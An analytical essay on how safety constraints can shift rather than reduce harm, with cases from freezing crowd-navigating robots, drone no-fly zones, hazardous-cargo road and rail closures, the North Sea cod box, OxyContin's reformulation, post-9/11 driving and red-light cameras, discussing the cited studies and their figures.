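In a dense crowd, a planner's safety limits can rule out every way forward. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. A typical planner predicts where each person will walk and avoids the space that person might occupy. Once the surroundings become complex enough, it classifies all forward paths as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

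One explanation is that the predictions are too vague. The further ahead the planner predicts, the larger the area in which each person might be, until the areas merge and block the whole passage. If so, better predictions of each person's path should free the robot. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* adopts an argument from earlier work that even perfect predictions wouldn't be enough for a planner with no model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, so a pedestrian may find a gap only because others saw them coming and moved aside. A planner that predicts everyone's path without considering how they will react to the robot misses the gaps they would open for it.

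The proposed remedy is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the planned path can depend on each side giving way a little. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues built a statistical model of this kind and tested it on a real robot in 488 runs through dense crowds. At close to one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as people who steered the robot by remote control. A state-of-the-art planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that reacts to whatever is nearby, a type common in robotic tour guides, failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

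The planner that assumed nobody would make way for the robot was less safe than the cooperative one, even though its assumption sounds more cautious. Tightening its limits would have left it with even fewer permitted moves. The cooperative planner can also be dangerous, because a robot that relies on people stepping aside could hit someone who doesn't notice it. Freezing also differs from a stop that a designer has planned, because the robot halts wherever it runs out of permitted moves. That may be in the middle of a stream of people, who then have to walk around it.

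### No-fly zones and people on the ground

A drone that breaks down in flight can kill someone below, so the risk to people on the ground builds up with every second over an inhabited area. *Risk-Aware UAV Trajectory Optimization Using Open Urban GIS Data* (2025), by researchers at the technical university in Dresden, calculates the risk of each segment of a flight as

$$\text{failure rate} \times \text{time over the segment} \times \text{probability that a crash there kills someone}$$

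and adds up the segments. A no-fly zone reduces the time over one area to zero and places no limit on the rest of the sum.

Planners often choose the rest of the route by distance. In *Locker-based Truck-Drone Routing with Integrated Considerations of Pickups, Deliveries, and No-Fly Zones* (2026), a drone whose straight path would cross a six-sided no-fly zone compares the clockwise and anticlockwise routes around it and takes the shorter one. If the shorter route were 3.0 kilometres over blocks of flats and the longer one 3.2 kilometres along a river, this rule would send the drone over the flats.

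A zone's effect on risk also depends on its purpose. The Dresden researchers list several reasons for restricting drones in Europe, including collisions with aircraft near airports, danger to roads and railways, noise over nature reserves and privacy in residential areas. *A hierarchical risk-aware UAV path-planning framework* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps risk in part of Jinan, China, on a scale from 0 to 1. Parks and water score close to zero, roads about 0.5 and the most dangerous residential areas about 0.7. A zone that protects a nature reserve from noise therefore closes some of the airspace where drones pose the least risk to people on the ground, and the drone may fly over a road instead. A privacy zone over housing is more likely to lower the risk.

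*Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023) converts limits on ground risk into three-dimensional volumes that drones must avoid. This keeps drones out of places where the risk exceeds the limit, but it does not restrict how long they may spend in places where the risk is just within the limit.

Several recent studies measure the effect of considering risk along the entire route. The Dresden researchers capped the ground risk of a whole flight at one death per 100 million flights and planned a route across their city. Wu and colleagues compared a planner that minimised distance with one that minimised risk. They also tested a two-stage system that first balances risk against distance, then refines the path for length and smoothness. *A Voxel-Based Optimal Path Planning Method for UAV Navigation in Smart Cities* (2025) compared a low-risk path through a virtual city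 with one that only avoided collisions. The last column below shows the change in total risk divided by the change in length.

| Comparison | Length | Total risk | Risk per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, whole-flight cap against straight line | +6% | −69% | −71% |
| Jinan, lowest-risk path against shortest path | +11% | −26% | −33% |
| Virtual city, low-risk path against collision-free path | +41% | −58% | −70% |
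| Jinan, two-stage system against standard planner | +19% | +19% | −0.1% |

In the first three comparisons, the longer route was safer. The Dresden drone needed only 14 extra seconds. It avoided busy streets, crossed main roads by the shortest line, and flew where trees and buildings would absorb some of the impact of a crash. The article reports a 72.2% reduction in risk, but its two totals, $1.51 \times 10^{-8}$ and $4.71 \times 10^{-9}$, give a reduction of about 69%.

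The two-stage system in Jinan had the opposite result. It had the lowest risk per metre of the four planners tested, by a small margin, but its path was 8,275 metres long, against 6,930 for the standard planner, and its total risk score was 880, against 738. A designer who chose by risk per metre would have picked the more dangerous route. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, and the result comes from a single flight with one set of settings. Over 30 random pairs of start and goal, the first stage alone cut risk per metre by about a third and lengthened the path by only 0.56%, so total risk must normally have fallen.

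Even very long detours can reduce total risk. The Dresden researchers also ran 1,034 simulations in randomly generated cities, where the routes averaged at least 80% longer than the straight line, partly because the streets formed a rectangular grid. Average total risk still fell by between 41% and 47%, depending on the type of drone. Some flights exceeded the whole-flight cap on every route the planner could find, and for the heaviest type of drone, only 36% of the simulated flights met it.

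*Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) describes a planner for emergency landings, where time is short. The planner searches for paths with a low combined risk to other aircraft and to people on the ground. In 72% of the cases, its path had a lower combined risk than one built from simple turns and straight lines. One detour passed over thinly populated land and reduced the cumulative ground risk.

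All these planners measured risk along the route, which a drone that only obeys no-fly zones does not do. The studies used straight, shortest or collision-free paths as their baselines. They show that a detour chosen to reduce risk can make people on the ground much safer, but they did not measure how no-fly zones affect total risk or how often they increase it. *Unmanned aerial vehicle traffic network design with risk mitigation* compared six measures of risk to minimise when planning a drone network for suburban Miami, including worst-case and variance-based ones. Minimising total risk, or the deviation in total risk, gave the best overall results at the lowest cost.

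## Closing roads and railways to dangerous cargo

The drone planners measured risk along each route and then chose the route themselves. In most places, a government that wants to keep gasoline trucks away from housing can only close roads to trucks with dangerous cargo, and the carriers that run the trucks choose their own way around the closures. Carriers want short trips, so a closure protects people only if fewer people live along the next-shortest route.

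Kara and Verter (2004) model this as a leader-follower problem in *Designing a Road Network for Hazardous Materials Transportation*. The regulator first decides which road links (stretches between two junctions) to leave open, aiming to minimize total exposure. Exposure is the number of people living near each truck's route, added up over all the trucks. Each carrier then takes the shortest route still open.

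Let $n_c$ be the number of trucks a year that make shipment $c$, meaning one type of cargo between one origin and one destination. Let $l_{ij}$ be the length of the link between junctions $i$ and $j$, and let $e_{ij}^{m}$ be the number of people who live close enough to that link to be in danger from a truck with cargo type $m$. The regulator sets $Y_{ij}^{m}$ to 1 to open the link to that cargo or to 0 to close it. The carriers set $X_{ij}^{c}$ to 1 if shipment $c$ uses the link and to 0 if it doesn't. With $m(c)$ as the cargo in shipment $c$, the regulator's problem is

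$$\min_{Y} \; \sum_{c} \sum_{(i,j)} n_c \, e_{ij}^{m(c)} X_{ij}^{c},$$

where $X$ is the solution to the carriers' problem,

$$\min_{X} \; \sum_{c} \sum_{(i,j)} n_c \, l_{ij} X_{ij}^{c} \quad \text{with} \quad X_{ij}^{c} \le Y_{ij}^{m(c)}.$$

The last condition keeps trucks off closed links. Another requires each shipment's links to form an unbroken route from origin to destination. The regulator's total depends on $X$, but the regulator controls only $Y$. Every shipment must also arrive, so carriers don't have the option to stop. Kara and Verter consider this realistic because the economy needs the cargo.

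Once the regulator has chosen the closures, the carriers' problem splits into a separate shortest-path problem for each shipment. Kara and Verter added the conditions for a shortest path to the regulator's problem as constraints, producing a single problem that commercial software can solve. Other versions of the model use tolls instead of closures, or assume that a carrier with two equally short routes takes the more harmful one.

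### Western Ontario

Kara and Verter applied the model to trucks carrying gasoline, fuel oil, alcohol, and petroleum and coal tar on the highways of Western Ontario. They included 53 shipments, which made up about 79,600 truck trips a year. Canadian emergency guidance calls for evacuating everyone within 800 metres of a spill of gasoline, fuel oil or alcohol, and within 1,600 metres for petroleum and coal tar. The model counts people who live within those distances of a truck's route as exposed, so one truck passing 1,000 people adds 1,000 truck-persons.

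| Regulation | Exposure (million truck-persons a year) | Total travel (million km) | Average trip (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,557.8 | 12.7 | 160 |
| Same closures for all cargoes | 491.7 | 28.2 | 354.6 |
| Separate closures for the two cargo groups | 481.6 | 27.9 | 351.5 |
| A route assigned to each shipment | 481.2 | 27.8 | 349.6 |

With the best separate closures, the trucks travel 2.2 times as far, but total exposure falls by 93%. Highways connect cities, so the shortest routes tend to run through crowded areas. The closures reduce the average number of people a truck exposes per kilometre from 516 without regulation to 17. The detours would have increased total exposure only if they had exposed more than about 45% as many people per kilometre as the original routes.

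The first row of the table is an estimate, because nobody records which routes the trucks take. Kara and Verter assumed that every truck takes the shortest route. If some drivers already avoid Toronto, the closures would achieve less.

The model also leaves out districts with fewer than 40 residents per square kilometre. Most of the detours probably run through such districts, given the average of only 17 people per kilometre, so the model omits the harm in many of the places that receive the extra trucks. Including that harm can't reverse the result. At 40 people per square kilometre, even the wider 1,600-metre zone would contain about 128 people per kilometre of road. Adding that many people to every kilometre driven would bring the total to about 4,050 million truck-persons, still well below the unregulated figure.

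A different measure of harm could reverse this conclusion. Exposure counts people who live near the road but not those driving on it. In 1993, a bus and a truck collided in Quebec and 20 people died, 18 of them because the truck's gasoline spilled and exploded. If every kilometre carried the same chance of a crash, the closures in Western Ontario would increase crashes by 120%, and a regulator who measured harm by the number of crashes would conclude that the policy had increased it.

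### A safe road that should stay closed

The best plan closes one road to some trucks even though it is their safest choice. The road, link 30 in the model, is the part of Highway 6 between Highways 401 and 403. It lies on the lowest-exposure route for 528 fuel-oil trucks a year that travel between Halton Hills and Ancaster. But the model applies the same closures to fuel oil and gasoline because they have the same evacuation distance, so opening the link to fuel oil would also open it to gasoline. The 1,434 gasoline trucks that travel between Mississauga and Brant County would then switch to the link because it is on their shortest route.

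There are far more gasoline trucks than fuel-oil trucks. For these two groups alone, opening the link increases total exposure if each gasoline truck adds more than 37% of what each fuel-oil truck saves. In Western Ontario the total would rise, so the best plan keeps Link 30 closed to both and sends the fuel-oil trucks along a route where they expose more people. The link stays open to petroleum and coal tar. If the regulator had to apply the same closures to all cargoes, another 2,565 trucks would have to leave their lowest-exposure routes.

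A simpler plan would be to find the safest route for each shipment, open every road on those routes and close the rest. Kara and Verter describe this as common practice in studies of transport risk. But a road the regulator opens for one shipment is open to others too, so carriers can combine these roads into shortcuts. In Western Ontario, the shortcuts would reduce the average trip from 349.6 to 348 kilometres but raise exposure to about 505 million truck-persons, 5% more than the plan predicted. That is worse than under any of the three kinds of regulation in the table, even though every truck's safest route is open.

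If the regulator could assign a route to each shipment, exposure would be about 2% lower and trips 1.4% shorter than with closures that apply equally to all cargoes. A closure aimed at one group of trucks also turns away others that would have done little harm on that road, and assigned routes avoid those detours. However, most regulators don't have the legal power to assign routes.

### How far the carriers will go

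Some trips in the best plan involve much longer detours than the average suggests. Verter and Kara (2008), in *A Path-Based Approach for Hazmat Transport Network Design*, looked at 571 gasoline trucks a year between Mississauga and Northumberland County. The closures would lengthen their trip from 217 to 1,005 kilometres. Each truck would expose about 10,500 people instead of 871,000, but the carrier would use its 54th choice of route. The 2004 study estimated that the whole plan would at least double transport costs, and Verter and Kara doubted that carriers would accept it.

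They therefore allowed only closures that leave each carrier at least one of its $K$ shortest routes. A larger $K$ gives the regulator more choice of closures but can leave carriers with longer routes.

| Shortest routes considered ($K$) | Trucks a year to which the average resident is exposed | Average trip (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 907 | 159.9 |
| 10 | 629 | 249.3 |
| 20 | 120 | 317.6 |
| 30 | 77 | 329.7 |
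| 60 or more | 67 | 351.5 |

When the carriers make only small concessions ($K = 2$ and $K = 3$), the results are the same as without regulation. Most of the possible reduction is reached by $K = 12$, when 43 of the 53 shipments already use their lowest-exposure route.

Limiting the length of detours can remove almost all of the benefit. When Verter and Kara allowed no trip to be more than 56% longer than the shortest route, the average trip was still 4% longer, but exposure fell only from 907 to 906 trucks per resident. For 23 of the shipments, every alternative exceeded this limit. With a limit of 154%, exposure fell to 267 trucks per resident and the average trip was 268 kilometres.

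This method works only if the regulator's list of routes includes the one a carrier would take. In a small example from the paper, a truck has a 12-minute route, and the regulator closes the first link of that route. The truck's best remaining option takes 17 minutes and rejoins the old route just after the closure. If the regulator has left that option off the list, the model predicts an 18-minute route through a different junction and counts the exposure along the wrong roads.

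A few closures can also redirect a lot of traffic. In a larger model of Ontario and Quebec with 84 shipments, Verter and Kara compared a mild plan with a strict one. The strict plan had 41% less exposure and 48% longer trips than the mild one, though it closed only five more links to one cargo group and three more to the other. The main difference was on the roads between Toronto and Montreal.

Both versions of the model minimise a total regardless of who bears it, so the best plan may concentrate trucks on a few roads. Verter and Kara warn that uneven exposure can provoke public opposition, but the Canadian regulators and carriers they worked with gave the issue low priority. In the United States, uneven exposure became central to a dispute over trains.

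### The ban around the Capitol

In January 2005, a train derailed in Graniteville, South Carolina, and released chlorine gas that killed nine people. Less than four weeks later, the council of Washington, D.C., passed a 90-day emergency ban on rail and truck shipments of explosives, flammable gases and poisonous materials within 2.2 miles (3.5 km) of the US Capitol. A carrier could get a permit only by showing that it had no practical alternative route.

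The council feared a terrorist attack more than an accident. It found, according to the *Findings* in the Code of the District of Columbia, that an attack on a large shipment near the Capitol could kill tens of thousands of people, and that using alternative routes would substantially reduce the aggregate risk from such attacks. The council was therefore claiming that rerouting would reduce the total risk as well as the District's share of it.

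CSX, the railroad most affected, estimated that the ban would add 2 million miles of travel a year for cars carrying hazardous materials (Hall, *USA Today*). A spokesman said that this would transfer the risk at best, and probably increase it. CSX also expected tank cars to bunch up in its yards in Baltimore, Cumberland, Philadelphia and Richmond while they waited for other routes (*Insurance Journal*, 2005). It couldn't refuse the cargo, because federal law requires railroads to carry hazardous materials (*Progressive Railroading*).

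The estimate of 2 million miles is hard to reconcile with another figure in Hall's report. CSX moved 11,000 cars of hazardous material through the city each year, and the ban would have rerouted fewer than 5% of them, or fewer than 550. To add 2 million miles, those cars would have to average over 3,600 extra miles each, which is more than the width of the country. The estimate may have included other cars from the same trains. It also came from a company that was suing to stop the ban, and mileage alone doesn't show how many people live along the new routes.

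Chin, Hwang and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, compared three alternatives in *Routing Hazardous Materials around the District of Columbia Area* and counted the people within half a mile of the tracks. Rerouting moderately increased the distance the cargo travelled and reduced the overall population at risk, but it shifted the burden from one place to others. On this measure the displacement ratio was above 0 and below 1, so the council was right that the total would fall, and CSX was right that other communities would face more risk.

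A half-mile strip is narrow for chlorine. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2008), a rule from the federal agency that regulates dangerous cargo, cites guidance to protect people at least 1.5 miles downwind at night, even if the spill is only the residue in an emptied tank car. A wider strip could change the size of the reduction. The population count also leaves out the time cars would spend standing in yards, which was one of the railroad's main objections.

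Shippers might have stopped using trains rather than reroute them. Chin told Transport Topics that trucks were a more feasible alternative than rerouting trains, because the road network offers far more routes, and that ships or barges would be better still. A comparison of rail routes alone would leave out any harm that moved to the roads.

CSX challenged the city's ban in court, and in April 2005 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the lawsuit continued. On 3 May, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Anthony A. Williams* (2005) and ordered a preliminary injunction, which blocked the ban before any final judgment. Federal regulations already covered the security of dangerous cargo on trains, so a local government could be stricter only if its rule addressed an essentially local hazard, was compatible with the federal rules and didn't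 unreasonably burden commerce between states. The court thought the ban would probably fail all three tests.

In weighing the burden on commerce, the judges considered what would happen if other places copied Washington's ban. California's senate was discussing a ban within three miles of the city hall of every city with more than 50,000 people. Baltimore and Philadelphia, where CSX expected its tank cars to accumulate, were also considering bans, according to Leonnig and Woodlee in the *Washington Post*. If a city on the detour closes its lines too, the trains need a second detour, which may be longer or more dangerous. The Oak Ridge result for one ban therefore can't be multiplied to predict the effect of many.

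The court did not decide whether the total risk would rise. The federal government argued that it would, because the cargo would spend longer in transit. The judges wrote only that the ban would move the danger of an attack, or part of it, to other places, and they gave no ratio of the risk added there to the risk removed locally.

A court can strike down a ban that moves danger to neighbouring areas, even if the ban lowers the total danger. Tatelman (2006), in *Legal Issues Concerning State and Local Authority to Restrict the Transportation*, a report for Congress, describes a 1981 Supreme Court case on Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers. Tatelman reads the decision as preventing a state from protecting its own citizens by diverting the burden of interstate commerce to other states. The report adds that a court might treat Washington, D.C., differently because of the terrorism threat.

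### Making railroads compare whole routes

Congress took another approach in a 2007 law, which directed the Department of Transportation to make railroads choose the safest and most secure route for their most dangerous cargo. PHMSA, part of the department, published an interim rule on 16 April 2008 that took effect on 1 June. It published the final rule on 26 November (PHMSA, 2008).

The rule is still in force. As set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Security Plans*, a railroad must do the following every year:

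1. Record which routes the covered cargo used and how many shipments each route carried.
2. Analyse the safety and security risks along those routes, including the yards.
3. Do the same for every practicable alternative over which it has authority to operate, and consider agreements to hand cargo to other railroads.
4. Select the practicable route with the least overall risk.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 172* lists 27 factors for the analysis. Among them, population density and nearby landmarks favour a detour around a city, while trip length, time in transit and track quality may count against one. A separate provision requires measures to limit how long cars stand in storage and to reduce the danger to population centres during that time.

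Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had asked for a national rule that would send the most dangerous cargo around densely populated areas. PHMSA refused, arguing that detours could add hundreds of miles and several days to a shipment, sometimes on worse track, with more handling and more time in yards. Most of the longer routes would still pass through urban areas, and power plants and military bases outside the cities could face more danger.

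PHMSA did not estimate how often these harms would exceed the benefit. The results from Western Ontario show that a much longer route can still expose far fewer people, although a railroad normally has fewer alternative routes than a truck. The harms may or may not exceed the benefit, so there is a good case for comparing actual routes.

Unlike a closure, the federal rule directly requires the carrier to minimise harm. But the railroad still does the analysis and still wants to keep its costs low. It may choose its own method, even a purely qualitative one, and the rule doesn't set weights for the 27 factors. A "practicable" route must also make economic sense, so a railroad can reject a safer route that costs too much. The Federal Railroad Administration can order a railroad to use another route if it finds the chosen one isn't the safest and most secure practicable option.

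The original rule covered large loads of explosives, bulk shipments of materials that are poisonous to inhale, and certain radioactive cargo. Regulators added trains carrying large amounts of flammable liquid in 2015 and last amended the section in June 2025. A companion provision overrides any state or local law that restricts hazardous cargo on a rail line, unless a state, local or tribal government owns the line. A city can therefore no longer impose a ban like Washington's on a private railroad. It can still tell the railroad about local risks. The rule restricts access to the route analyses to people with a need to know, so residents along a selected route can't check whether the choice reduced the total risk.

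## Bans that move people to other places and products

A railroad has to deliver its cargo by whatever route the rules leave open, but people facing a ban can usually also wait, give up or switch to something else. Researchers have studied what people did in four well-known cases involving a fishing ground, a painkiller, air travel after September 2001 and cameras at traffic lights.

### The North Sea cod closure

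The North Sea's spawning stock of cod reached a record low in 2001. The European Commission responded by closing a large part of the sea, from mid-February to the end of April, to all fleets that catch cod. This "cod box" covered important grounds for Dutch beam trawlers, which drag nets along the seabed for sole and plaice but also catch some cod. The closure didn't limit the total amount of fishing, so the boats could fish elsewhere.

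*Effort allocation of the Dutch beam trawl fleet* (Rijnsdorp, Piet and Poos, 2001) compared the boats' logbooks from the closure with those from earlier years. Large trawlers had been making about 100 trips a week in the northern waters that stayed open. In the first week of the closure they made 141 there, many along the edge of the closed area. The boats got in one another's way, and their revenue for a day's fishing fell about 40% from the week before. A later analysis, *An "experiment" on effort allocation of fishing vessels*, estimates that the catch rate fell 14% in the first week. Some boats left the North Sea rather than move to the open waters in the south, probably because the rough ground there requires special gear. When the closed area reopened, the trawlers made more trips there than in any week before the closure, and within three weeks the catch rate was back to normal.

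The closure increased the cod's spawning potential by less than 1%, according to an official evaluation summarised by Rätz (2003) in *Meeting on Cod Assessment and Technical Measures*. Most of the spawning stock was outside the closed area, and boats may have caught more than usual before the closure began. Rijnsdorp and colleagues add that spawning in the southernmost ground normally peaks before mid-February.

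The evaluation also modelled year-round closures. If a closure covered the areas where surveys found 80% of the adult cod, or 80% of the young cod, displaced fishing would cancel about 15 to 40% of the benefit (a displacement ratio of 0.15 to 0.4). For the area that the Commission actually closed, displaced fishing would cancel essentially all of the benefit. A permanent closure there could slightly raise the risk to the stock, because boats would catch more young cod.

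The closure may have been worse for the seabed than for the fish. Dinmore, Duplisea and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of a large-scale area closure on patterns of fishing disturbance*, put the trawlers' observed response to the cod box into a model of how trawling affects seabed animals. They predicted that repeating the closure every year would spread trawling more evenly and push some of it onto previously unfished seabed. The total production of worms, shellfish and other invertebrates would fall slightly, and some places would have fewer of them for several years.

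The damage can grow even if the amount of trawling doesn't, because a trawl does more harm on untouched seabed than on seabed that has already been trawled. Hiddink, Hutton and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting the effects of area closures and fishing effort restrictions*, simulated these measures for British beam trawlers in the southern and central North Sea. They assumed that skippers who lose a fishing ground choose among the others by past catch rates. The last column below gives the weight of invertebrates on the seabed after 25 years, as a share of what it would be without any trawling, past or present.

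| Measure | Trawling in the study area | Invertebrates after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 81.6% |
| Close the areas that supply 80% of the cod catch | 113% | 79.9% |
| The same closure, with total trawling held constant | 100% | 80.8% |
| Close areas with low catches, with total trawling held constant | 100% | 83.3% |
| Cut every boat's days at sea by 20% | 80% | 83.1% |

Closing the busiest cod grounds left the seabed in worse condition overall, partly because boats moved into the study area from elsewhere. But when the closure covered only 40% of the cod catch and total trawling stayed constant, the seabed's condition improved very slightly. It also improved when the closed areas were ones that few boats used, since there was little fishing to displace and the seabed there could recover.

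The main weakness of this case is that the evidence of net harm comes only from models. Dinmore and colleagues predicted the damage to invertebrates instead of measuring it before and after the closure, and the predicted effect was small. The Dutch fleet had also agreed to keep its boats in port for three weeks and to use more selective nets, so the logbooks don't show the effect of the closure alone. The simulation leaves out skippers who deliberately look for new grounds, as some did in 2001, which probably makes closures look better than they are. It also leaves out fish that would multiply in a closed area and eat the invertebrates, so it may overstate the recovery there.

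A permanent closure could eventually do better than a seasonal one. In one simulation by Hiddink and colleagues, a permanent closure reduced the invertebrates for about 15 years but produced a net gain after 55 years. A seasonal closure displaces trawlers every year and then lets them back before the seabed can recover. *Anticipating how spatial fishing restrictions in EU waters perform* (2025) used six models of fisheries and ecosystems and found that moving fishing without reducing it may cancel the intended benefits. In the models, well-placed closures still did more for species and habitats in the long term than enforcing restrictions in existing protected areas.

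### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill could get the whole dose at once by swallowing, snorting or injecting it. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced it that year and stopped shipping the old one in August. The new pill physically constrained one way of taking one drug. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

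Heroin acts on the body in a similar way. Over the same four years, the national death rate from heroin overdoses rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Many other things changed in those years, including state prescribing laws, so the timing alone doesn't show that the new pill caused the increase.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, got around this by comparing states. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The new pill should have made more difference where more people had misused the old one. The study fitted the equation

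$$Y_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \delta_t M_s + \varepsilon_{st},$$

where $Y_{st}$ is the heroin death rate in state $s$ and year $t$, and $M_s$ is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the change. The term $\alpha_s$ absorbs permanent differences between states, $\gamma_t$ absorbs changes that affected the whole country, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\delta_t$ then measures how much higher heroin deaths were, in each year, in states with more misuse. If the new pill pushed people to heroin, $\delta_t$ should be flat until 2010 and rise afterwards.

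Before 2010, heroin deaths had almost no correlation with OxyContin misuse. By 2013, one additional percentage point of earlier misuse went with 2.2 to 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, depending on the other factors in the equation. A full percentage point is more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. A more typical difference between states added 0.5 deaths per 100,000 in the simplest version of the estimate, nearly half the previous average. OxyContin misuse predicted the rise but general painkiller misuse did not, which makes broader opioid policies a less likely cause. Extrapolated to the whole country, the results imply that the new pill caused up to 80% of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

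The effect on total deaths depends on how many prescription opioid deaths the new pill prevented, and that estimate is much less certain. In the simplest version of the analysis, there were 1.1 fewer prescription opioid deaths and 2.2 more heroin deaths, a displacement ratio of 2. In a version with more controls, there were 0.3 fewer and 2.8 more, a ratio above 9. Neither ratio is reliable, because neither estimate of the fall in prescription opioid deaths is statistically distinguishable from zero. The study's estimate for all overdose deaths combined avoids this problem and shows no net effect.

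Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) reached the same result in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* by a different method, looking for sudden breaks in the trends. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month, faster where people already had better access to heroin and opioids. A heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented, so the displacement ratio was 1.

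In a 2016 review that Alpert and colleagues discuss, Compton and colleagues objected that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Heroin deaths did rise slightly from 2007, but this doesn't explain why the rise accelerated abruptly in 2010 or why the acceleration was concentrated in states with more OxyContin misuse.

A stronger objection is that these studies cover only a few years and mostly capture people who were already misusing opioids. A hard-to-crush pill may also keep other people from starting, as Alpert pointed out to the American Economic Association, and that benefit would take longer to appear. But *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) found that over a longer period the new pill caused illicit drug markets to grow and evolve. A larger illicit market can reach people who never took OxyContin, so the displacement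 ratio may have risen above 1 in later years. The 2018 study had already found some evidence of additional deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid more dangerous than oxycodone.

### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Flying is much safer than driving, so more people died. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) estimated that the switch caused 327 additional road deaths a month in late 2001, after accounting for weather, road conditions and existing trends. The effect weakened over time, but the total may have reached 2,300 deaths. Another version of the study gives 344 deaths a month and a total of about 2,170. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer put the number at about 1,600 in the year after the attacks, a figure that Bosveld popularized in *How Terrorism Paranoia Killed 1,600 Americans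 in 2002*.

These figures differ because they rely on different estimates of how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks. The autumn of 2001 was unusual in other ways, and some drivers may have crashed because they were anxious or distracted, not because they had given up a flight. But road deaths rose more in states with more highway miles and more cars per inhabitant, where people could more easily drive instead of fly. The size of the effect is disputable, but all the estimates show a rise in total deaths.

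However, this mostly shows the effect of fear, since no rule told people not to fly. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) studied the effect of two security measures that Congress required after the attacks. Airports introduced the measures at different times, so the economists could compare airports that already had a measure in place with those that didn't. Baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6% overall and about 9% on flights from the 50 busiest airports. Putting the federal government in charge of screening passengers had little effect.

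The difference between the two measures suggests that passengers were responding to inconvenience rather than to security itself. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time* simulated several travel corridors and found that airlines would have had 32% of the market with inspections of about two hours, as immediately after the attacks, and 49% with inspections of ten minutes. Cutting the time from twenty minutes to ten brought little additional benefit, so a screening programme can probably avoid most of the displacement without being extremely fast.

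Baggage screening therefore led to more road deaths if some of the lost passengers drove instead, though others stayed at home. Nobody can say whether it raised total deaths, because it may also have prevented attacks. We don't know how many people those attacks would have killed, so we can't calculate a displacement ratio for the rule.

### Red-light cameras

A red-light camera photographs cars that enter an intersection after the light turns red, and the owner receives a fine. Its main purpose is to prevent side-on collisions between a car running the light and one crossing its path. But a driver who wants to avoid a fine may brake suddenly on yellow, and the car behind may not stop in time.

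Cities tend to install cameras at intersections that have recently had many crashes. Some of those intersections just had an unlucky year, so crashes there would probably fall even without a camera. Houston offered a better test because its voters banned the cameras in a 2010 referendum, which ended the whole programme for reasons unrelated to any one intersection's recent crash record. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks*, used 12 years of police records that gave each crash's location. They found that the cameras had changed the mix of crashes, but found no evidence of a reduction in the total number of crashes or injuries.

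This is close to full displacement, with two reservations. The study could have missed a modest benefit or harm, because crashes that injure people are rare at any one intersection. Crash counts, like crime counts, also don't reflect differences in severity, and a side-on collision usually does more damage than a rear-end one. Gallagher and Fisher found that injury rates hadn't changed either, which partly addresses this second concern.

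Other evidence favours the cameras. Streetsblog's *Crashes Doubled After Houston Banned Red Light Cameras* (2015) reported police figures for Houston intersections that appear to contradict the study. But a simple comparison of crashes before and after the ban can't separate the cameras' effect from other changes in the city's traffic. A 2005 evaluation of seven US jurisdictions, by Council, Persaud and colleagues for the Federal Highway Administration, is a more serious challenge. It found about 25% fewer side-on crashes and about 15% more rear-end crashes, and a modest net benefit when crashes were weighted by cost.

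Both studies may be right, because the result depends on the mix of crashes at an intersection before the camera is installed. If a camera always has the effects that Council and colleagues found, then at an intersection with 20 side-on and 10 rear-end crashes a year, it prevents 5 crashes and causes 1.5, or 0.3 for each one prevented. At an intersection with 5 side-on and 20 rear-end crashes, it prevents 1.25 and causes 3, or 2.4 for each one prevented. Gallagher made a similar point to the American Economic Association, saying that cameras could work at intersections where side-on crashes are consistently frequent. For most places, Gallagher recommended changing the intersection itself, such as by building a roundabout, which doesn't rely on drivers responding well to the threat of a fine. Texas banned the cameras statewide in 2019.

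### Comparing the substitutes

The displacement ratio $D$ in cases like these is the product of two numbers. Let $s$ be how many times people use the substitute for each use of the original that the constraint prevents, and let $h$ be the harm from one use of the substitute divided by the harm from one use of the original. Then

$$D = s \times h.$$

A close substitute makes $s$ larger, but it's harmful only if $h$ is large enough too.

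| Case | How easily people could switch | Harm per use, compared with the original | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod closure | Very easily, if the boat had the right gear | Higher on untouched seabed | Almost none for cod; a small increase in seabed damage, in models |
| OxyContin reformulation | Easily where heroin was available | Higher | No change in overdose deaths by 2013; possibly an increase later |
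| Fear of flying | Easily on shorter trips | Much higher | A clear increase in deaths |
| Baggage screening | Easily on shorter trips | Much higher for those who drove | Unknown |
| Red-light cameras in Houston | Instantly, by braking | Usually lower | No detectable change in crashes or injuries |

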